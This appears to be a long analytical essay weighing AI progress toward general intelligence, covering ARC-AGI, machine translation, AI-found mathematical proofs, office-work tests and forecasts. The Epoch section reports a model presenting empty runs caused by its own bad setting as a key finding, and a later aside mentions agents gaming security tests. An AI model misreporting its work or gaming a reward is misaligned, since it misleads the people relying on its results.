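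The charge is fair against anyone who treats the latest low score as proof of a dead end. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a score near zero at launch results from how it selects tasks. Such a score shows that some weakness exists, but not how large it is or how long it will last. The score of half a percent in March 2026 looked enormously far from human performance, but models had closed nearly all of the gap by September.

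Chollet doubts that language models alone can reach general intelligence. He and his colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the series was never meant to have a final version, because it measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which shifts as AI improves. Chollet gave the stopping rule in December 2024: general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

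This rule defines success, which answers the charge that nothing could count as success. It also makes a single score less informative than how hard the designers have to work to find the next gap and how quickly developers close it. The trend on those measures favors the proponents. In 2019 Chollet could stump language models with puzzles that take half a minute. By 2026 ARC Prize needed a game studio to do it, and developers still caught up in six months. Part of the acceleration must come from increased attention, however. Few people tried to beat ARC-AGI-1 in its early years, whereas four leading labs reported their ARC-AGI results in 2025 and over 8,000 teams entered the 2026 competitions.

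The stopping rule is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because designers can only use tasks that are quick to run and score. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Learning a new job takes a person months and depends on colleagues, tacit knowledge and unwritten goals. People find much of this easy, but turning it into a benchmark would be very expensive. ARC Prize could therefore run out of tests while AI still has weaknesses.

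ARC-AGI-4 may already be moving away from the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Most people don't find it easy to come up with a new idea, and if untrained testers also struggle with the new tasks, a low score will no longer show a gap between models and ordinary people.

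## Results on the goals themselves: translation, mathematics and office work

Benchmarks stand in for the work that people want done, but some of that work can be examined directly. Translation was Bar-Hillel's own goal. In mathematics, famous open problems give a clear standard of success. Much of the cognitive work that the goal covers is office work, where language models have done much worse than in translation or mathematics.

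### Calling in Bar-Hillel's bet

Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962 that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators," even for scientific texts. A symposium in Israel reviewed his forecasts in June 1995. In *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, Macklovitch (1996) argued that they had almost entirely held up. He knew of no estimate that gave machines more than 5% of the world translation market, and he thought even 5% was generous. Machine translation was economical in narrow subjects with restricted language, such as Canadian weather bulletins, and for readers who would accept a rough translation. Elsewhere, having people correct the output cost too much.

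Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his day. After thirty-five years of handwritten dictionaries, grammars and inference rules, systems could reason about the world only in toy domains. By then everyone in the field accepted his main point, that translating unrestricted text takes knowledge of the world.

His "never" also depended on an assumption about the form this knowledge must take. *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) sets out the argument. A translating machine has to process meaning, and Bar-Hillel believed that only a system of logic could supply the necessary rules of inference. But logic works on artificial notations, so someone would first have to find a way to convert ordinary sentences into one. That conversion requires knowledge of the world, which Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a machine. The argument is reasonable if knowledge has to consist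 of logical statements, but a network that learns to predict text never makes the conversion.

Bar-Hillel had briefly considered an idea closer to what worked. He hoped that computers could make up for their lack of understanding by exploiting the redundancy of text better than human readers do. By 1962 he had given up this hope, and he also advised against ever letting a machine choose between translations for "purely frequential reasons."

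The speakers in 1995 were almost as pessimistic about the method that eventually succeeded. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere were building statistical systems that learned from texts and their translations. Macklovitch did not count this as the radical change of approach that Bar-Hillel had called for, because the aim was still a translating robot. He expected such machines to remain marginal for "many, many years." Nirenburg thought the open-endedness of language would eventually stop statistical methods. But he also pointed out that chess programs with little knowledge of strategy were beating programs with more, and that rule-based translation might likewise lose to statistical methods.

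Statistical translation gave way to neural translation. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. The researchers of the 1950s had therefore committed the first-step fallacy, because better dictionaries and grammars did not lead to the goal and others got much closer to it with different methods.

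### Machine translation since then

To translate "The box was in the pen" into German, a model has to choose between *Stift* (a writing pen) and *Laufstall* (a playpen). After a passage about a little boy and his toy box, a well-trained model gives *Laufstall* a much higher probability. Current models can do this, but the sentence is now a poor test because writers on translation have quoted and explained it for more than sixty years.

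Less famous sentences make a better test. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), Vivek Iyer, Pinzhen Chen and Alexandra Birch used sentences with highly ambiguous words or rare senses of words. With well-chosen examples in the prompt or some extra training, language models matched or beat leading translation systems in four of five language directions. This comparison was with other machines, so it doesn't show whether the models meet Bar-Hillel's standard of translating as well as a person.

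Comparisons between machine and human translation depend heavily on who judges them and how much text the judges see. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual contest. In 2019, machines appeared to equal or beat human translators of news in three language directions. Antonio Toral repeated the evaluation with more context around each sentence and more proficient judges. His paper *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019* (2020) rejected all the claims except parity for English to German.

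A result in one language direction and on one kind of text is enough to refute "never approach," but not to show that machines can replace translators in general. By 2025, ordinary test sentences had become so easy that they no longer separated the best systems, a very different problem from the impasse of 1962. WMT's organizers subtitled that year's report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. They had selected difficult texts, asked for translations of whole documents and paid professionals to mark the errors. An average score is still a poor measure of how often a machine mistranslates a contract or a novel.

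### Fluid flow and matrix multiplication

A model can't copy the answer to an open problem from its training data, because nobody has written the answer yet. Between September and November 2026, AI systems helped settle three of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up," meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after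 hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, found with a great deal of help from AI, that needs no outside force. Such a force might seem to make the problem easier, since it can push the fluid toward a blowup.

The second problem is how many operations it takes to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, when each has n rows and n columns. The method taught in school takes about n^3. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since even writing down the answer takes n^2 steps. In October, OpenAI released a machine-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, this method takes a billion operations, compared with a trillion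 for the school method.

On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent lower than 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this disproves the old conjecture that the exponent is 2. Retrieving what experts had written would have pointed a model toward the wrong answer.

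Shpilka (2026) worked through the faster method and wrote it up for other researchers within weeks, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI wrote its result about the exponent in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside rebuild of the 592 files compiled without errors and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

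### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that depend on the hypothesis.

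On November 20, Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, along with a proof of a generalized version for a related family of functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how they worked. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6 to November 16. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar statement for certain curves over finite number systems, but one part of that method has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate the missing part. He also writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

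Alpöge published a four-page note and an uncommented Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish.

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to know that the proof is correct. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The remaining risks are that the theorem has been misstated, that the library proves something slightly different, or that the kernel has a bug.

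The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, because it was part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

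### Solved but not yet understood

Three days after the first Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving these problems is only a proxy for it.

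Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for mathematical understanding, because a person who solved one nearly always had to find ideas that other people could learn and use elsewhere. The Riemann proof came without that understanding, since nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end when it appeared. The number of solved problems could turn out to be like the height of the monkey in the first-step argument, which climbs a tree but makes no progress toward reaching the moon.

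This comparison is too harsh if the goal is AI that does a mathematician's work, because proving theorems is a large part of that work. It is more accurate to say that AI has done the part a computer can check, but lags in choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers.

The explanation may follow soon. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all the checks the next day. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also used three companies' models to draft a guide for human readers. The 265-page version of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright.

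A computer can check a shortened proof by counting the lines and confirming that the theorem is unchanged, but no program can confirm that a chapter has made an idea clear. If automatic checking matters, we would expect faster progress on the short proof than on the guide. That is what happened, though a few days of work on each is very little evidence.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch AI tested models directly on office work by giving them its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

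In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff scored the models' work against the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

That does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. Bar-Hillel's translation program, which settled sixteen words in twenty, had the same problem.

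Some failures were easy to see. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Another failure was worse because someone who read only the write-up might have taken it for a real result. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

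In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, although those two lead Epoch's own capabilities index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index.

The negative verdict is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with the ARC-AGI series, a test that drops the tasks models can do will make them look unready. Eleven tasks at one research organization are also a small sample of office work.

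### Other measurements of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known measurement that favors the models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to design tasks based on their own work. They found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts. Models beat the human standard soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that this makes GDPval a poor guide to when AI will take over jobs, since a model can beat people at the set tasks long before it can do the job.

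Three other tests used work closer to what a client or employer would assign. The Remote Labor Index, from 2025, took 240 freelance projects in 23 fields and had people judge whether a client would have accepted the result. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) set ten programming tasks in private code licensed from companies, such as billing customers correctly or moving them to a new system. Surge AI gave agents 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records, and the agents had to find problems in the records that the client might have overlooked.

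| Measurement | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Acceptable as commissioned work | 2.5% of projects |
| Surge AI, tax | At least 95% of the requirements | 10.8% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Specific Labs, company code | Task resolved | 38.8% of attempts (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Hong and colleagues, October | All of the requirements | 65% of the requirements on average |

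The rows use different standards, so comparing them does not show which kinds of work are harder. The Remote Labor Index figure is a year old and comes from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have far surpassed on other tests. Specific Labs and Surge AI sell to AI developers, so they have some interest in showing that models still need better data and tests.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, and concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are simpler than a whole job because they are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do the job.

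### Half a million lines in eleven days

Models have done much better at some very large programming jobs. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude did the work in 11 days, supervised by one engineer.

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was larger and needed more people. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November, the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with a team in support. He estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two, and that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

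These jobs are far longer than the ones in Specific Labs' test, where the best model failed more than 60% of the time. The obvious difference is that in a rewrite, the old program already does what the new one should do, so an agent can run both, compare the results and fix whatever differs. An agent that has to change how a company bills its customers has no finished version to compare with, and it also has to learn the company's own rules. Unlike in the test, engineers could also correct the rewrites during the work.

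### What a check is worth

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that models succeed where a program can check the answer. These checks provide the reliable reward that reasoning training needs, and they also help when people use the model.

A short calculation shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a person needs H hours to do a task and R hours to review a model's attempt. The attempt is good enough with probability p, and otherwise the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with the model is

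R + (1 − p)H

which is less than H only if R is less than pH. At the 10.8% success rate on tax assignments, using the model saves time only if reviewing the work takes less than about a tenth as long as doing it. With a proof checker, R is almost zero, so even a tiny chance of success is worthwhile. Ten thousand agents can try, and people need to look only at the attempt that passes. (The formula ignores the price of the model and assumes that a failed draft is useless, which is often too pessimistic.)

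Macklovitch blamed machine translation's low market share in 1995 on the cost of correcting its output. Hong and colleagues explain in the same way why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores.

But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. Machine translation became good, although no program can decide whether a translation is right, because people had already produced an enormous number of examples for models to learn from. Models also did well on GDPval, where human experts judged the work. Plentiful examples and a complete brief can apparently make up for the lack of an automatic check.

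A checkable answer doesn't guarantee success either. Tax law has definite rules, and a professional can check a finished return against a list, but the difficulty in Surge AI's assignments was working out what the client needed before applying the rules. Much of the difficulty at Epoch was similar. Models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at picking up a style from examples or deciding which experiment would be informative. Proving a theorem differs from these tasks because a computer can check the proof and the goal is stated exactly. These two advantages usually occur together, so most of the evidence can't separate their effects.

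Neither account easily explains the results of the Remote Labor Index. Its projects came with briefs and files, yet models failed almost all of them. In about 46% of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in about 36% it was incomplete or malformed. Some projects called for video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which the models of 2025 handled badly for reasons that may have little to do with checking or unclear instructions.

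### A limit or a lag

If office work is only lagging, the same approach should work there once developers have better ways to reward good work. A list of requirements like Epoch's already provides a partial check, and developers could write such lists for many kinds of work, have a model grade the attempts and train on the scores. The charting task also went from failure to everyday use without a new method. In February, Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work at Epoch to AI. It failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

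There may also be a limit, because writing good requirements takes experts' time and a model may learn only to satisfy the list, much as agents learned to steal flags in security tests. Some requirements also become clear only after the work is done. A badly designed experiment can look fine until someone asks why a fifth of the runs were empty, and a list written beforehand might not include that question.

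Only translation has a long enough history to compare. In 1995, machine translation seemed to have reached a limit. Rule-based systems had, but after a lag of a few decades machines got past it when researchers changed the method. Office work could face a lasting limit or a similar lag, and a score of 65% is consistent with both.

A fixed set of tasks would help to tell a lag from a limit. If models' scores on open-ended requirements rise at about the same rate as their scores on coding and data analysis, a lag is more likely. If the coding scores reach 100% while the open-ended scores stay flat through several generations of models, that would be much better evidence of a limit than any result from a single year. Epoch could run this comparison by keeping the tasks that models have already passed and reporting the two kinds of requirement separately.

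## How skeptics and proponents read the evidence

A score of 65% on office work could reflect either a temporary lag or a lasting limit, so it gives neither skeptics nor proponents a reason to change their minds. Another way to compare the two sides is to check their earlier predictions. Someone who understood why language models were improving, or why they were about to stop improving, should have been right more often about what came next.

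Skeptics and proponents have both made claims definite enough to check against events up to December 5, 2026. A claim is borne out if what it describes has happened or still holds, and refuted if the opposite has happened or its deadline has passed without it coming true. Everything else is undecided, including forecasts not yet due. Many of the claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term usually means something close to AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work.

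### Bergstrom and West's four limits

*The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in an online course about chatbots by University of Washington professors Bergstrom and West, defines the fallacy as the belief that even greater progress is inevitable because recent progress has been surprisingly large. The lesson explicitly applies the fallacy to language models.

They begin by imitating an enthusiast who admits that language models can't do math, can't write good scientific papers and often hallucinate, but insists that the models will only get better. Models have since improved at math, as the enthusiast predicted, and they hallucinate much less on short factual questions. Whether they can write good scientific papers is undecided, since GPT-6 Astra could still mistake its own missing data for a finding. The enthusiast's reasoning is still unsound, because one improvement doesn't make the next inevitable.

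Bergstrom and West then name four limits of language models. The most fundamental is that handling rare situations will be "difficult or impossible without an underlying logical model" and some concept of having a body. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that a self-driving car with millions of miles of training can crash into an overturned truck, while a person taking their first driving lesson would know to stop.

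The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are designed to be unfamiliar, and Astra beat the human baseline on nearly all the levels. ARC Prize reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This refutes the claim of impossibility, at least for small games with fixed rules. But Astra wrote itself a logical model of each game. One of its notes, "L8: hub q2 (8↓)," recorded the level and the orientation of a rotating part. Bergstrom and West may have been right that a system needs such a model but wrong that language models would lack one. These games don't test whether a system also needs a body, so that question is undecided.

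They also expected that developers would "soon" run into serious problems as human text ran out and models trained on their own output. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy a hundred times. The prediction has been wrong for the two years since, as OpenAI's loss fell faster than before. Developers avoid the degradation by keeping the original text.

Bergstrom and West worried about search for a similar reason. In January 2025 they asked Google how much $50 an hour comes to in a year. The answer is $104,000 at 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, but Google's AI summary gave an average of $67,254 from a job site. Poor sources are still a problem, but on at least one hard test, search halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5.

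Bergstrom and West also claim that a narrow model trained on carefully chosen data will probably beat a general one at any specific task. They reason from the "curse of multilinguality," the finding that a model trained on many languages gets worse at each of them. The evidence mostly refutes their claim. OpenAI reports that the same Astra model leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and computer use. Even on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which suit specialized programs unusually well, GPT-6.2 scored higher than the best specialized program, though the two were tested on different hidden sets of puzzles. Specialized models can still cost less, and the lesson recommends looking for cheaper alternatives.

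Their last claim, that we will continue to need a human in the loop, has held so far. A mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, engineers supervised the large software rewrites, and Epoch's staff would have rejected all the office work that models produced. The claim has no end date, so it could still prove false.

### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, gave skeptics their best-known phrase in the title of his 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and language models are one example. Marcus wrote that scaling laws were only observations that might not hold forever, and that the field was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns.

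The claim of diminishing returns is refuted if it meant that progress would soon stall, because GPT-4 appeared a year after the claim and the loss of OpenAI's models was still falling in 2026. If it meant only that each gain takes more compute than the last, the scaling laws had implied that since 2020.

Marcus also cited a Google paper which found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. His own example was a prompt he wrote with Ernest Davis about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." The pattern in the Google paper has not lasted either. Larger models have since tended to make fewer false statements than smaller ones of the same family, though much of the general improvement came from better training after pretraining.

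Three years later, Marcus argued in a New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (2025), that GPT-5 had shown "decisively that scaling has lost steam." He pointed out that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. Five months after the essay, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast. This acceleration refutes Marcus's claim if "scaling" means the whole effort to improve pretraining. If it means only adding more data and hardware, the claim is undecided, because OpenAI has not explained what caused the acceleration.

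Two forecasts in the same essay are not yet due. Marcus thought that the chance of AGI by 2027 was remote and that "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, might well surpass pure scaling by 2030.

Marcus told Communications of the ACM in 2025 that talk of diminishing returns went back to his 2022 essay, which he said was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Mind Matters (2025) quotes him as writing that this view had "gone mainstream," but whether it is correct is undecided. In February 2025 he also wrote, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. This was true, but it does not show that scaling will keep failing, because any unfinished project has yet to reach its goal.

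Marcus's position had changed by late 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that the model seemed to be a genuine advance. He predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended work. Epoch's tests the next month matched his prediction.

Marcus called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but compared it to Deep Blue's win at chess, which did not generalize to much else. The proof relied on Lean and its mathematics library, more than two million lines that people had written over many years. He pointed out that medicine and business have nothing like it.

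The comparison is right about the library but too harsh on the model, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and do at least some office work. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge credits Claude with the proof's decisive idea.

Much of Marcus's case now concerns money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he grants that one can argue reliability is improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He is disputing the fourth premise of first-step reasoning, that someone will be able to afford the remaining steps, and this objection could be correct even if the approach would eventually work.

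### Narayanan and Kapoor on the myths of scaling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case against extrapolation in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), arguing that people had misunderstood the research that made scaling look predictable. The evidence supports them. Developers can forecast loss very accurately, but no one has found a reliable way to use loss to predict when a model will gain a particular ability.

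They also saw signs that developers had already reached the limit of high-quality training data. This argument for an early stop is refuted. Either developers had not reached the limit or it mattered less than it seemed to. Their third observation, that the industry was under strong pressure to make models smaller, is undecided for the leading systems because labs rarely publish how large those systems are.

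Narayanan and Kapoor subtitled the essay "Scaling will run out. The question is when." The prediction has no date, so nobody can refute it, and almost everyone would accept it because no company can multiply its spending forever.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote again that December, with Benedikt Ströbl, after the reports of a slowdown. They describe how most of the industry believed that scaling would continue for the foreseeable future, until three news reports changed that belief within about a month. This is a good reason not to treat insiders' beliefs as strong evidence for either side. Many insiders read the same reports, so their opinions are not independent, and two years later the loss data contradicted the new belief as well.

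### LeCun, Chollet and Mitchell

LeCun's best-known and most absolute claim, made in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, is that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe." The claim is undecided and may stay that way, because developers now also train their leading models on images and with rewards for correct solutions. The evidence is less favorable to his separate argument that errors must compound in long outputs, since models now write very long proofs. He still holds his general view, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds AI around models of the physical world.

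In June 2024, when Chollet was launching a million-dollar prize for solving ARC-AGI-1, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a language model might reach 80% on it within a year (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet was "pretty skeptical." Six months later, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with more compute, so his doubt was wrong if o3 counts as a language model. He had also said that a high score would mean little if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. OpenAI did train o3 on public puzzles, but the public training set contained only 400.

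In the same interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by probably five to ten years, because it had led other labs to stop publishing their best research and because the excitement over language models had drawn money and talent away from everything else. He called the models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI." His estimate can't be checked, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. It also assumes that language models are not on the path to AGI, which is the question in dispute. If they are, the money they attracted probably sped up progress.

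Chollet also said he would change his mind if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new to it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 go a long way toward meeting that condition. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls them meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and their goals are fixed. The foundation also admits it was wrong to expect that models would keep needing more actions than people even once they could win. Leading models that work out a game's rules generally play it about as efficiently as a person.

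The title of Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, refers to models' uneven ability. A person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but a model may solve advanced mathematics and then fail at something much simpler. Astra, for example, solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems in September but misread the results of its own small experiment in October.

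However, one of her examples, Apple's kiwi problem, was already out of date. A rerun three months earlier had found that clearly irrelevant details hardly affected current models.

Mitchell also writes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. She quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. The evidence partly supports her. The models that lead Epoch's capabilities index also came out ahead in its tests of office work, so benchmarks help predict which model is better. They are much worse at predicting whether the best model is good enough to do the work.

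### The proponents' forecasts

Proponents have made more forecasts with deadlines, which makes them easier to score.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will outperform radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Refuted |
| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Refuted |
| Amodei: models might do all of a software engineer's work | January 2026 | January 2027 | Undecided |
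| Amodei: AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner: models could do an AI researcher's job | June 2024 | 2027 | Undecided |

Both forecasts that have come due were wrong, but they are not a fair sample, since skeptics quote them because they failed. The Yale Review notes that AI had still not replaced any radiologists ten years after Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training them. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was early rather than completely wrong. His company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, a year after his deadline. But his forecast was about code in general, and Anthropic is not a typical company.

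The deadline for Amodei's forecast about software engineers is a month away. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent show how much of the work models can now do, but people still directed both, and the best model failed most of the tasks in Specific Labs' test of company code. The forecast probably won't come true, though Amodei said only that it might.

Bergstrom and West use his forecast for 2026 or 2027 as the epigraph to their lesson. The forecast sets a higher standard than the goal, because "better than almost all humans" means better than most specialists at their own jobs. No system met that standard in 2026, and the results on office work suggest that a great deal would have to change for one to meet it in 2027.

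In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, counted three sources of progress. Larger computers and better algorithms would each contribute about a threefold gain per year, or roughly tenfold together. The third source, which he called "unhobbling," was changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it more time to reason and access to tools. He concluded it was strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

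His growth rate is close to the twelvefold figure that follows from Epoch's estimates. The question is undecided, with evidence on both sides. Models now finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, but when models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

Sutskever has argued for both sides. In 2023 he said that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world. In November 2024 he told Reuters that gains from pretraining had leveled off, and at a conference the next month he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. The evidence refutes a lasting leveling-off. His prediction that pretraining will end is undecided, and he gave no date for it. In autumn 2025 he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," which he considered a fundamental problem. ARC-AGI-3 has weakened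 that claim but can't settle it, because its games take only minutes.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made the boldest recent claim when he said at the launch of Astra in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this is a claim about how people will someday look back on the present, much as they now look back on the first smartphone. The claim is therefore still undecided. If Brockman had claimed that Astra could already do nearly all human cognitive work, the results of the office tests would refute him.

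Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at a dinner in November 2026 when someone asked whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. As Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relates, he woke the next morning to the news of Alpöge's proof. ("Stochastic parrots" is a critical name for language models from 2021, and he was using it ironically.)

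Skeptics have mostly been wrong when they named a task that models could not do or said that progress was about to stop, while proponents have mostly been wrong about how soon models would take over whole jobs. Both errors would follow from treating a job as a collection of test questions, since failing the questions would then seem to rule out progress, and passing them would seem to show that models can almost do the job.

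### Is it still the same method?

Some of these verdicts depend on what counts as a language model. GPT-3 in 2020 was a network that predicted text. A leading system in 2026 has been trained extensively to reason, runs code and works inside a harness. Skeptics can say that scaling failed and new ideas made up for it, while proponents can say that those ideas improved the same technology.

The skeptics' argument has four premises:

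1. The original claim was that larger models trained on more text would reach the goal.
2. By 2024, larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing large gains.
3. Most of the progress since then has come from reasoning training, tools and harnesses.
4. These additions rest on different ideas from pretraining.

If all four premises are true, the original approach was a dead end, and the later success came from other methods. Newport (2025), in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, illustrates the second and third premises with a car analogy, in which pretraining builds the vehicle and later training "soups it up." In his account, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but when the next car disappointed, companies began tuning the ones they had.

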